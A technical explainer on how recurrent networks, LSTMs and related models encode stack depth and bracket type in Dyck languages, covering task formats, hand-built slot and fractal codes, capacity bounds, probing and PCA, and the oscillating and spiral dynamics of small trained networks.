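# How recurrent networks represent stack depth and bracket type in Dyck languages, and what energy and PCA analyses show

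## Bracket languages, stacks and recurrent networks

A Dyck language is a set of correctly nested bracket strings. Dyck-1 has one kind of bracket, so it includes `(()())` but not `())(`. Dyck-k has k kinds, and each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket, so Dyck-2 includes `([])` but not `([)]`. These languages isolate nesting, the property that lets one clause of a sentence sit inside another. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be built from some Dyck-k. Context-free languages include most programming-language syntax.

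A recurrent neural network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-length vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. To predict closing brackets correctly, it has to keep some record in that vector of the brackets that are still open. Dyck strings are good for studying how networks do this because an experimenter knows what a correct memory would contain after every symbol.

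The depth at a given point in a string is the number of brackets still open, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) defines Dyck-(k, m) as the strings of Dyck-k whose depth never exceeds m. The paper bounds the depth because unlimited nesting is a poor model of what speakers do. People rarely embed clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three levels deep.

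### Running the stack by hand

The standard way to check nesting is with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Each opening bracket goes on top (a push), and each closing bracket removes the top item (a pop). Here is the stack for the Dyck-2 string `([][()])`, with its top at the right.

| Symbol read | Depth | Stack | Legal closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
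| `[` | 2 | `([` | `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `([` | `]` |
| `(` | 3 | `([(` | `)` |
| `)` | 2 | `([` | `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
| `)` | 0 | empty | none |

The legal closing bracket depends only on the top of the stack. But the network has to store the first `(` through six more symbols before its partner arrives, even though for much of that time it doesn't affect which closing bracket is legal. A network that stored only the top would give the correct answer after the first `[`, but couldn't determine the next legal closing bracket once that `[` was closed.

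With one kind of bracket, every item on the stack is identical, so its height describes the stack completely. A single counter is therefore enough. It adds one for each opening bracket, subtracts one for each closing bracket, and accepts the string if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. With two kinds, depth is not enough, because the prefixes `((` and `([` both have depth 2 but need different closing brackets. The memory also has to keep the brackets in order, because separate counters for each type can't distinguish `([` from `[(` and would accept `([)]`.

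Bounding the depth changes the problem in another way. If at most m brackets can be open at once, only finitely many different stacks exist, and a machine with one state for each of them (a finite automaton) can track the language without any stack at all. For Dyck-(30, 5), the language in the fast-slow experiments of 2026, the possible stacks number

1 + 30 + 900 + 27,000 + 810,000 + 24,300,000 = 25,137,931,

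where the terms count stacks of depth zero to five. (The total that Hewitt and colleagues print, k^(m+1) − 1, leaves out a division by k − 1.) Picking out one stack among 25,137,931 takes about 24.6 bits.

That is less than a single 32-bit number holds, so capacity is not the obstacle. The difficulty is arranging the information so that the network can add an item, remove an item and read off the top using the simple arithmetic of its layers. Hewitt and colleagues proved that a number of hidden units proportional to m log k is enough, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Without the depth bound, there are infinitely many stacks, so a network with a fixed number of units at fixed precision must represent some different stacks with the same hidden state.

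### The networks

Every recurrent network follows the same scheme,

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t),

where x_t is the symbol at step t, h_t is the hidden state after reading it, and training fixes the function f. In the simplest version, f multiplies the old state and the new input by two matrices, adds them, and squashes each entry of the result into a limited range.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds a second vector, the cell state, and gates. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the input and the previous hidden state. They control how much old content stays in the cell state, how much new content enters it, and how much reaches the hidden state.

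State-space models such as Mamba use a simpler update. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) writes it as h_t = A(x_t) ∘ h_(t−1) + B(x_t). The network multiplies each entry of the old state by a factor and adds an increment, both of which depend only on the layer's current input. With every factor set to 1 and increments of +1 or −1, the state acts as a counter. The paper also proves that two such layers can handle any Dyck-(k, m) without simulating a stack, by computing the depth first and then remembering the latest opening bracket at each depth. A trained network's success on these languages is therefore not enough to show that it has a stack.

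A transformer keeps a vector for every earlier symbol and uses attention to combine those vectors at each step, so it doesn't need to summarise the past in a single state. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that the number of open brackets explained at most 42% of the variation in a transformer's hidden states, while the full sequence of brackets so far explained about 97%. This transformer had not reduced its past to the count, although the count is all that needs to be remembered with one bracket type.

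### Three ways to pose the task

Researchers put the bracket problem to networks in several forms, and a score in one form does not translate into a score in another.

In the classical form of the task, the network reads a whole string and classifies it as inside or outside the language. This matches the mathematical definition, but it requires incorrect strings as well as correct ones, and a poor choice of incorrect strings can invalidate the test. For example, suppose the test uses random strings of 40 symbols over two bracket types. A network that ran only the Dyck-1 counter, ignoring bracket type and the order in which different types must close, would still correctly reject 99.4% of them, because random strings almost never balance even when type is ignored.

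Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, dealt with this by generating half of their candidate incorrect strings from correct ones, using a few random insertions, deletions and replacements. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. On Dyck-(2, 3), the simple recurrent network averaged 95% accuracy, the LSTM 91% and the transformer 70%, where guessing gives about 50%. The transformer did worst on incorrect strings one or two edits away from a correct one, which is where a shortcut would fail. Judging whole strings also makes training harder, because each string supplies only one bit of feedback, at the end.

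In a second form of the task, the model predicts, after every symbol, the set of symbols that could legally come next. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, chose this form because it needs no incorrect strings, and they doubt that anyone can easily design incorrect strings that rule out shortcuts. Every opening bracket is legal if the depth is below the bound, the closing bracket that matches the top of the stack is legal if the depth is above zero, and the end of the string is legal if the depth is zero.

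For Dyck-(30, 5), the answer at each step consists of 61 yes-or-no entries, one for each of the 30 opening brackets, the 30 closing brackets and the end marker. At depths one to four, a network that always answered "any opening bracket, nothing else" would get 60 of the 61 right without any memory. For this reason, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, count a string as correct only if all the entries are right at every step, and Altabaa and colleagues do the same. However, this rule doesn't measure how badly a network fails on a string. A network with a 1% chance of error at each position, independently, will fail about 63% of strings with 100 positions, and it will get the same score as a network that loses the stack entirely on 63% of strings.

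The answer format can also hide an ability the model has. When Altabaa and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-5 reason before answering, it solved most of their task settings at the largest size but still failed on Dyck. They attribute this to the requirement to give the full legal set at every position. That seems right, because a model that managed graph problems in the same test should be able to track two bracket types.

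In the third form, the network predicts only the bracket that closes the current top of the stack. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to test its fast-slow model, a recurrent network that updates its hidden state several times per symbol. After `({[]` the answer is `}`, and when the stack is empty the answer is a star. Every position has exactly one right answer. Plain next-symbol prediction would penalize even a perfect network, because no network can predict which of 30 brackets will open next.

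In this form of the task, a network needs no memory to answer correctly right after an opening bracket, because the answer is that bracket's partner. Opening brackets make up half of any complete string, so this alone gives a per-symbol accuracy of about 50%, whereas guessing at random among 30 types would give about 3%. An accuracy of 80% therefore means roughly 60% on the positions that need memory. The task also doesn't require the network to predict whether another bracket may open, so it doesn't test whether the network knows the depth limit.

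### Longer, deeper and differently patterned strings

An in-distribution test uses new strings generated in the same way as the training strings. An out-of-distribution test for brackets changes the length, depth or pattern of the strings. Length and depth are easy to confuse because longer random strings tend to be nested more deeply.

Bhattamishra and colleagues separated the effects of length and depth. They trained LSTMs on Dyck-2 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. With unrestricted depth, the share of strings handled perfectly fell from 99.5% at the training lengths to 75.1% at 52 to 100 symbols. When they capped the depth at 10 in training and testing, the share was 99.6% at 52 to 100 symbols and 96.0% at 102 to 150. Much of the drop on longer strings therefore came from their greater depth. *MapFormer* (2025) also tests a transformer variant on the two changes separately, with strings up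 to four times the training length and up to twelve levels beyond the training depth.

A depth test is more demanding than a length test. If no training string goes deeper than five levels, the data don't determine what should happen at the sixth. A finite automaton with one state for each possible stack of up to five brackets would handle Dyck-(30, 5) perfectly but have no state for a sixth open bracket. A network can therefore fail beyond the training depth even if it has learned the training language completely, while success suggests that it treats a new level the way it treats the old ones.

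Even within the depth limit, though, a network cannot memorise every stack individually. Takashiro and colleagues trained on 10,000 strings of at most 40 symbols, or at most 400,000 positions, so the training data could have included fewer than 2% of the 25,137,931 possible stacks. A network that does well on new random strings must apply what it learned about some stacks to others.

The pattern can change while length and depth stay the same. An n-regular run starts with some random opening brackets, then repeats n openings followed by n closings any number of times. In the 1-regular run `[()()()…`, the correct answers alternate between `)` and `]`. Half of them follow from the symbol just read, and the other half require the network to retain the first `[` throughout the repetition. This is a demanding but narrow test of how long a network can retain a bracket. If the run opens with four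 brackets instead of one, the lower three never return to the top of the stack, so a network could lose them without lowering its score.

Takashiro and colleagues use "in-distribution" for random strings of up to 2,560 symbols, 64 times the maximum length in training, and "out-of-distribution" only for their 1-regular runs, so the labels need some care when comparing papers.

### Two ways of looking inside

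Accuracy measures whether a network gets the brackets right, but not what its hidden state contains. Two standard tools for studying the hidden state both begin by recording it at many positions in many strings.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the hidden-state vectors vary most. It subtracts the average vector, finds the direction of largest spread, then the direction of largest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Hidden states with several hundred dimensions can then be plotted along the first two or three of these directions, and the points coloured by depth or bracket type. PCA doesn't use those labels, so any grouping by depth in the plot was already present in the hidden states. But the directions of largest variation need not be the most important. Most of the variation might reflect the symbol just read, while the third item of the stack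 is encoded in a much smaller variation that the plot omits.

A linear probe instead starts from labels for a chosen variable, such as the type of the second bracket from the top. The researcher freezes the network and trains a simple classifier to predict the variable, scoring each possible answer with a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. If the probe beats chance on strings it was not trained on, the variable is decodable, meaning that a weighted sum can extract it from the hidden state. With 30 bracket types, chance is one in 30. The network may still not use a decodable variable in its later computations.

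A successful probe for the top of the stack is unsurprising, because the network already has to identify the matching bracket, and its final layer is usually a weighted sum much like the probe. Probes for the items underneath are more informative, because keeping those items does not improve the network's current prediction.

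## How a fixed-size hidden state can store a bounded stack

How a network stores the stack in its hidden state determines what a probe or a PCA plot can find. A network can do this in several ways, and theorists have constructed some of them by choosing every weight by hand. A hand-built network proves that a certain kind of memory is possible, but it is no evidence that training will produce it. In *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs*, a companion essay to their 2020 paper, Hewitt and colleagues write that they proved recurrent networks can simulate a bounded stack, "not that they learn to do this".

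### A slot for each open bracket

Hewitt and colleagues divide the hidden state into m slots, one for each bracket that can be open at once. In the simplest version, each slot has k units, one for each bracket type, and a bracket of type i sets the i-th unit to 1 and the rest to 0. Slot 1 always holds the top of the stack. To push, the network shifts the contents of every slot down by one and writes the new bracket into slot 1. To pop, it shifts them up by one, so the second item becomes the top.

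Each shift multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix. Pushing and popping need different matrices, but a simple recurrent network has only one, so the construction doubles the size of the hidden state. One half holds the stack after an opening bracket, the other half holds it after a closing bracket, and the half not in use contains only zeros. At each step the network adds the halves together, computes both the pushed and the popped version of the stack, and sends one to each half. The incoming symbol also adds a large negative number to every unit in the unused half, so the squashing function sets those units to zero.

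Here are one push and one pop in Dyck-(2, 3), starting from the prefix `([`. The code is 10 for `(`, 01 for `[`, and 00 for an empty slot.

| Symbol read | Stack, top first | Push half | Pop half |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | `[` `(` | 01 10 00 | 00 00 00 |
| `(` | `(` `[` `(` | 10 01 10 | 00 00 00 |
| `)` | `[` `(` | 00 00 00 | 01 10 00 |

The pop restores the original stack but not the original hidden state. A PCA plot of this network could therefore show two separate points for one stack, depending on whether the last symbol opened or closed a bracket. A linear probe can read the same stack from both states by giving matching units in the two halves the same weight.

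This network's weights are so large that the computer rounds every unit's value to exactly 0 or 1, so the network can store a bracket for thousands of steps without errors building up.

An LSTM can store the same stack with half the units, because its gates allow stored brackets to stay in place. In the LSTM, slot 1 holds the bottom of the stack, and the last occupied slot holds the top. On a push, the network sends the new bracket to every slot, but the input gate writes it only to the first free one. On a pop, the forget gate erases the top slot. The cell state holds the whole stack, but the output gate passes only the top slot to the hidden state. The gates depend on the position of the top, which they get from the previous hidden state, where only the top slot is occupied.

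The cell state of this LSTM holds every bracket on the stack, but the hidden state encodes only the depth and the top bracket. An analyst who probed only the hidden state could easily conclude that the network had lost the other brackets.

### How few units are enough

With k units per slot, Dyck-(30, 5) takes 300 units in the simple network and 150 in the LSTM. This is wasteful, since five bits are enough to number 30 types, but the output layer has to recognise each type with a weighted sum, and some bit patterns contain all the 1s of another. A sum that just adds up the 1s of 001, for example, scores equally high on 011. Hewitt and colleagues therefore store each pattern together with its complement (001 becomes 001110), so that a wrong type always matches in fewer places than the right one. They also add ⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1 units with a fixed value in every occupied slot, which shift the scores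 so that the right type gets 1 and every other type gets 0 or less.

A slot then needs 3⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1 units, which is 14 for 30 types. The simple network has m slots in each of its two halves, so its size is

2m(3⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1) = 6m⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2m,

or 140 units for Dyck-(30, 5). The LSTM needs 70. For comparison, Hewitt and colleagues consider a vocabulary of 100,000 types nested three deep. Their LSTM would handle it with 150 units, while the standard method of building a finite automaton into a network would take about 10²⁰.

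Their lower bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose a network has just read m opening brackets. There are k^m possible sequences. If two of them led to the same hidden state, the network would have to make the same predictions after both, but the closing brackets that are correct for one sequence are wrong for the other. So the network needs at least k^m different hidden states. With d units of p bits each, it has at most 2^(dp), and therefore

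d ≥ m log₂ k / p.

For Dyck-(30, 5), m log₂ k is about 24.5 bits, so the network needs at least 25 units if each holds one bit, or one unit if each holds 32 bits. This bound applies to any architecture because the argument assumes nothing about how the network computes its updates or predictions. It does assume that the network must be right about every stack, so a network that is right only most of the time could use fewer bits.

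Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024), in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs*, point out that the complements are unnecessary, and they give a simple network with 2m⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ units, which is 50 instead of 140 for Dyck-(30, 5). For example, a weighted sum can tell 001 from 011 without complements if the middle bit has a negative weight. But removing the complements makes depth harder to read from the hidden state. In the 140-unit network, every open bracket switches on exactly nine units, so the hidden state sums to nine times the depth. In the 50-unit network, a bracket switches on between one and four units depending on its type, and no weighted sum gives the depth exactly.

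Hewitt and colleagues had suggested that compact stacks might help to explain why recurrent networks handle syntax so well. Svete and colleagues' main result is that the same compression works for any memory of a fixed number of symbols that the network updates with a few fixed shifts, as long as a linear output layer can read the predictions from it. The network needs one copy of the memory for each kind of shift. Brackets need two copies, one for shifting up and one for shifting down. An n-gram model, which predicts the next symbol from the last few and ignores nesting, needs only one, because every new symbol pushes the oldest one out. By their formula, remembering the last five symbols of a string with 30 bracket types takes 30 units, fewer than the stack takes. So a recurrent network's ability to store a stack compactly is not a reason to expect it to use a stack rather than another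 of these memories. Svete and colleagues leave open which of them a network would learn.

Hewitt and colleagues did train some LSTMs, with the number of units set by their formula. They used up to 128 bracket types and depths of three and five, and tested on strings up to twice as long as the longest in training. A closing bracket counted as correct if the network gave the right type more than 80% of the probability it assigned to closing brackets. After training on 20 million symbols, the error was below 0.01% in every configuration. For 128 types and depth five, the training data had covered only about 0.03% of the 34 billion possible stacks, and 31% of those that came up in testing. (Their text also gives the first figure as 0.3%, but 20 million symbols can't visit 100 million stacks.)

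These LSTMs had clearly not memorised the stacks one by one. They also show that training can succeed in a network this small. The experiment did not examine whether the networks arranged their cell states in slots.

### A whole stack in one number

The lower bound does not rule out storing the entire stack in a single unit, if that unit is precise enough. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, used this idea to prove that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine. They replaced the machine's tape with two stacks, stored each stack as a fraction between 0 and 1, and estimated that 1,058 units would be enough for a universal machine.

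Take two bracket types and label them b = 0 and b = 1. An empty stack is s = 0, and the operations are

push b: s → s/4 + (2b + 1)/4

pop b: s → 4s − (2b + 1).

If the state s starts at 0, pushing a 0 gives 0.25. Pushing a 1 on top of it gives 0.0625 + 0.75 = 0.8125. Popping the 1 gives 3.25 − 3 = 0.25, the value before that push, and popping the 0 gives 0. To read the top, the network computes 4s − 2 and clamps the result to [0, 1]. This gives 1 at s = 0.8125 and 0 at s = 0.25.

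Written in base 4, s has one digit for each item, 1 if b = 0 and 3 if b = 1. The top of the stack is the first digit after the point, so 0.8125 is 0.31 in base 4. If the top is 0, s lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and if the top is 1, it lies between 0.75 and 1. A continuous function can tell these ranges apart because the unused digits 0 and 2 leave a gap between them. In ordinary binary the ranges would touch. Each range contains a smaller copy of the same pattern for the second item, and the pattern repeats for each deeper item, which makes the set of possible values a fractal.

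Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, adapted the code to networks that read one symbol at a time, and to any number n of bracket types. Pushing type i changes s to (s + 2i)/(2n + 1), and popping it changes s to (2n + 1)s − 2i. Pushing divides and popping multiplies, so one unit with a fixed weight can't do both. Their network uses two units, one for the value after a push and one for the value after a pop, and a large negative input shuts off the wrong one. The two halves of the slot network work the same way, but here each half holds a single number.

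Using two units instead of 140 depends entirely on precision. In the base-4 code, each push moves the older digits two binary places to the right. A standard 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it holds 12 items exactly. With a thirteenth, rounding corrupts the last digit, which belongs to the oldest bracket. The network would still close the recent brackets correctly and fail only at the bottom of the stack.

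With 30 types the base is 61, and each item uses about 5.9 binary digits. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic runs out of precision after four open brackets, one short of what Dyck-(30, 5) requires, even though the stacks carry only 24.6 bits of information. The gaps between the digits use the extra precision. Each pop also multiplies any rounding error by 61, and this code has no equivalent of the slot network's saturated units to remove it.

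*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) implements the 1992 construction and lists the precision it needs as growing in proportion to the simulated machine's memory use. The 2021 survey *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* likewise warns that storing large objects in single neurons quickly runs into hardware limits. The fractal code is therefore only theoretical for deep stacks. But an ordinary network has more than enough precision for two bracket types and a depth of three or four, so an analyst can't rule out the fractal code there on precision grounds.

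### A counter, and a search that missed the stack

The most compact code is a counter, which stores only the depth and suffices for Dyck-1. Depths from zero to five take about 2.6 bits. With 30 bracket types, a counter shows that some closing bracket is legal but not which one.

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, found such a counter without designing it. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones, and they scored each network on its size plus how badly it fitted the data. For Dyck-1, with 500 training strings, the best-scoring network had one unit whose value was always 1 minus the number of open brackets. The network was small enough for them to prove that it never allows a closing bracket without an open one to match, or lets the string end before every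 bracket is closed.

They then tried Dyck-2, first building a 23-unit solution by hand to be sure that one existed. It stores the stack as a whole number in base 3: a push multiplies the number by 3 and adds 1 or 2, a pop divides it by 3 and discards the remainder, and the remainder on division by 3 gives the top bracket. This reverses the digit order of the fractal code, making the newest bracket the least significant digit. The number grows with depth, and when precision runs out (after 15 items in 32-bit arithmetic), rounding damages the newest bracket first.

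The search never found this hand-built network or one as good, even though Lan and colleagues had doubled the population. The hand-built network scored better on the measure that the search was minimising than any network it found. The best of those kept the probability of illegal symbols below 0.5% at 99.3% of steps, but it still failed to balance some strings. Lan and colleagues suspect that a stack may be useful only when complete, which would leave a search that improves networks in small steps with no way to reach one. Most researchers train networks by gradient descent, which may well behave differently.

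### What each code would look like from outside

In the constructions above, the designer gives each unit a specific role. Training does not require this, so a trained network could spread each slot over all of its units. A linear probe can still decode such a slot because it can put a weight on every unit. Trained networks may also use codes not listed above, such as the spirals of some small networks or the "onion" codes of some gated networks, which separate items by scale.

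The slot codes are the easiest to decode. A linear probe can recover the depth and every item on the stack. The simple network always keeps the top item in slot 1, so a probe for the top trained on stacks of depth two would also work at depth five. In the LSTM's cell state, each bracket's slot is set by its position counted from the bottom, so the top moves to a new slot with every push and the same probe would fail.

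The fractal code is much harder to decode with a linear probe. With two types, a single threshold on s separates the two possible top items. But the four stacks of depth two sit at 0.3125, 0.4375, 0.8125 and 0.9375, and the lower item alternates between 0 and 1 in that order, so no single threshold can separate its two values. A threshold can't separate depth one from depth two either, because 0.75, a stack of depth one, lies between the depth-two stacks at 0.4375 and 0.8125. PCA would also be misleading, because if both types are equally common, the top item accounts for about 94% of the variance of s among deep stacks, and each item below it accounts for a sixteenth as much as the one above. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a bracket is missing from the hidden state.

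| Code | Is depth linearly readable? | Are the stack entries linearly readable? | Does a type keep its direction at every depth? | What happens beyond the depth limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots, top first (140-unit simple network) | Yes | Yes, all of them | Yes, at a fixed distance from the top | The oldest bracket drops out |
| Slots, bottom first (70-unit LSTM, cell state) | Yes | Yes, all of them | Only at a fixed distance from the bottom | The new bracket is lost and the hidden state goes blank |
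| Fractal number | No | Only the top | Yes, but each item has a smaller scale than the one above it | It keeps working until precision runs out, then loses the oldest bracket |
| Counter | Yes | No | It stores no types | It keeps counting until the unit reaches its maximum |

Both slot networks fail when a sixth bracket opens in a network built for five, but the LSTM fails sooner. In the simple network, the shift pushes the oldest bracket off the end. The five newest still close correctly, so the error appears only at the last closing bracket. The LSTM has no free slot, so its input gate lets nothing in. Its output gate closes on every slot because its weights are set for a top that has moved up by one slot. The hidden state is then all zeros, as it would be for an empty stack, and the next prediction is wrong.

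A trained network may have a depth limit even when it has spare units, because each slot has its own weights and training on strings of depth five never uses the weights for a sixth slot. The counter and the fractal code apply the same weights at every depth, so a network that learned either exactly from shallow strings would already have the rule for deeper ones.

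## Spirals and oscillations in small trained networks

A trained network learns its own code, so researchers have to work it out from the hidden states. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, used PCA to do this for a simple recurrent network that predicted the next word of English-like sentences. The network had 70 hidden units and a vocabulary of 23 items. The grammar allowed relative clauses inside other relative clauses, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". The network has to remember whether each subject was singular or plural until its verb arrives, and the verbs come in the reverse order of the subjects, so the task is much like matching two types of bracket.

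The network could not learn the task when it was trained on the full mixture of sentences from the start. Elman therefore began with 10,000 sentences without relative clauses, then raised the share of complex sentences in stages to 75%.

He froze the weights, ran the training sentences through the network, recorded the hidden state after every word and computed the principal components. He then plotted individual sentences as paths along one or two components at a time. The second component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. The paths for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" stayed apart through the relative clause and came together at the main verb. An item on a stack should likewise stay in memory while something else is open above it and disappear after use.

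Depth showed up on the first and eleventh principal components, so a plot of only the first two or three would have missed part of it. Every clause followed roughly the same path from subject to verb to object, but the path of an embedded clause lay further to the left and slightly lower. A second embedding shifted it again, and after about three levels the pattern degraded. Elman illustrated the effect with four sentences and wrote that it held for all sentences of the same form, but he reported no measure of how well position predicted depth.

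In one of the four sentences, "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", each clause's verb appears before the next clause begins, so the network can predict the rest without information from earlier clauses. The hidden state still followed a different path for each of the two relative clauses, so it distinguished depths even where the task didn't require it.

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, called the 1991 analysis "suggestive at best" and moved to a much smaller problem. Their strings had n opening brackets followed by n closing ones, such as `((()))`, a language they and later researchers write as aⁿbⁿ. Their networks had two hidden units, so every hidden state is a point in a square.

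### Fixed points, contraction and expansion

Once the weights are frozen, each symbol moves the hidden state by a rule that never changes. There is one map for opening brackets and another for closing brackets. A fixed point of a map is a state x* that the map leaves where it is. Close to x* the map is almost linear, so along certain directions it multiplies the displacement from x* by a constant at every step:

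x_(t+1) − x* ≈ λ(x_t − x*).

The constants λ are the eigenvalues of the map's matrix of partial derivatives at x*. If λ is between −1 and 1, the state moves closer to the fixed point (contraction), and if it is outside that range, the state moves away (expansion). A negative λ also makes the state oscillate, jumping to the opposite side of the fixed point at every step. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state spiral in or out. With two hidden units, each fixed point has two eigenvalues. A fixed point that attracts along one direction and repels along another is a saddle point.

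One contraction and one expansion are enough to build a counter. Rodriguez and Wiles, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, give an example with a single unit z:

opening bracket: z → z/2 + 1/2

closing bracket: z → 2z − 1.

The paper gives the closing rule as 2z − 0.5, but its listed values require 2z − 1. Starting from 0, the string `((()))` gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Both maps have their fixed point at 1. The distance from it starts at 1, halves with each opening bracket and doubles with each closing bracket. It returns to 1 exactly when the string is complete, so the output layer can recognise the end with a threshold on this distance anywhere between 0.5 and 1. This is essentially the fractal code with only one kind of item to store.

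If training gets the second rate slightly wrong, each closing bracket might multiply the distance by 1.9. One opening and one closing bracket would then multiply it by 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95, and n of each would leave 0.95ⁿ of the starting distance, which is 0.86 after three levels and 0.60 after ten. The threshold has to lie below the distance after the last closing bracket and above the distance one bracket earlier. For n = 1 the earlier distance is 0.5, so the threshold must be above 0.5, but 0.95ⁿ drops below 0.5 at n = 14. With the best possible threshold, this network would count correctly up to 13 levels and then signal the end one bracket late. With a threshold of 0.75, it would already fail at six.

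### Counting by oscillation

Wiles and Elman trained 20 networks on strings with n from 1 to 11. Both hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected one to act as a counter, rising or falling steadily with each opening bracket. After two million training symbols, four networks were correct up to n = 12 and one up to n = 18, but after three million, none was correct beyond n = 11.

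Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, explained how the network counts by oscillating. Each opening bracket moves the state closer to an attracting fixed point, alternating between its two sides. The first closing bracket sends the state across the state space to near a saddle point. Further closing brackets push it away from the saddle, again alternating sides, until the last one carries it over the line where the output layer switches from predicting a closing bracket to predicting the start of a new string.

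The mechanism requires the opening map's contraction rate and the closing map's expansion rate to be near reciprocals, as in the worked example. The attracting point must also lie on the line along which the saddle attracts. The jump between the two regions then removes the large distance between them but preserves the small displacement that holds the count.

*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), an earlier technical report, gives the rates for four networks of this kind. Multiplying each pair of rates shows how close the two are to being reciprocals.

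| Longest n handled | Opening rate | Closing rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | −0.710 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

The two networks that counted furthest have products close to 1, but they are also the two that oscillate, so we cannot separate the two effects with only four networks. Oscillation may well help by itself. Just before the last closing bracket, an oscillating network's state is on the opposite side of the saddle from its final state, so the threshold only has to separate the final state from the one two steps earlier. At a rate of −1.455, those two states differ by a factor of about 2.1, whereas consecutive states differ by a factor of about 1.5.

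While the opening brackets are arriving, the internal state determines the depth, because a shrinking oscillation never returns to the same position. Wiles and Elman thought instead that nobody could read the exact count from the state, just as a snapshot of a child on a swing doesn't show how many times the child has swung. The count would still be hard to extract with a linear probe. If each opening bracket multiplies the displacement by −0.7, depths one to four correspond to displacements of −0.7, 0.49, −0.34 and 0.24, and no linear function maps these to 1, 2, 3 and 4.

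Networks learn this solution with difficulty and easily lose it during training. In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues examined about 200 successful networks with two hidden units. All of them oscillated, and their weights fell into eight groups that were symmetrical versions of one solution. For the network to oscillate many times before settling, one unit must contract slowly and the other must expand slowly, so both are close to λ = −1, the boundary between attraction and repulsion. A small weight change can push a unit across this boundary and make the network miscount. The error gradient is also erratic near the boundary, so ordinary training tends to make large, damaging weight changes.

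A later result suggests that stable training would not be enough either. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) reports that El-Naggar and colleagues showed that the optimal counting solution of a simple one-layer network does not minimize either of two common training objectives, cross-entropy and mean squared error. Their network used a different activation function from the networks above, but if the same holds for those networks, further training would move even a perfect counter away from that solution.

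### Oscillations and spirals compared

In *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, Bodén and Blair (2003) used a different network and found another way of counting. Their "sequential cascaded network" also has two state units, but the input symbol multiplies the old state. Opening and closing brackets can therefore have entirely separate weights, unlike in a simple recurrent network.

They trained 1,200 of these networks on strings of n opening and n closing brackets, with n up to 10. About 150 succeeded, and roughly 80% of those counted by oscillation. In a sample of 60, the average rates were −0.68 and −1.42, with an average product of 0.96, so the slight mismatch in the worked example is realistic. The position of the attracting point also met the second condition almost exactly.

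About 15% of the successful networks used what Bodén and Blair call entangled spirals. The fixed points of the opening and closing maps are close together, on average 0.05 apart in a unit square. Opening brackets make the state spiral in towards the opening map's fixed point, and closing brackets make it spiral out from the closing map's fixed point in the opposite direction. The average eigenvalues correspond to a turn of about 60 degrees per symbol for both maps. Simple recurrent networks with two units never learned this solution, presumably because their shared weights cannot rotate the state in both directions.

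The spirals' rates had average sizes of 0.97 and 1.27, so they are not reciprocals. Their product, 1.23, would multiply the distance by about eight over ten levels if the maps were linear. Bodén and Blair's conditions for a working spiral instead require the two angles to match and the expansion to be large enough for the whole spiral. The linear approximation is accurate only close to the fixed points, and the squashing function must limit the expansion further out. The fixed-point analysis therefore explains the oscillating networks better than the spirals.

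The two solutions also differ in what the state records besides depth. In the oscillating networks, `(((` and `((((())` both have depth 3 but lead to states in different parts of the square, because one ends with an opening bracket and the other with a closing bracket. The state therefore encodes both the depth and whether the last bracket was opening or closing, as in the hand-built slot network with its push half and pop half. In the spiral networks, the state after `((` is approximately the same as after `(((())`. These languages have only one bracket type, so the extra information in the oscillating networks does not encode type.

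To measure generalisation, Bodén and Blair trained each successful network further and recorded its best performance at any point. The oscillating networks reached n = 18.9 on average and 29 at most, compared with 12.6 and 19 for the spiralling networks. These figures describe brief peaks, because such networks easily lose their solutions.

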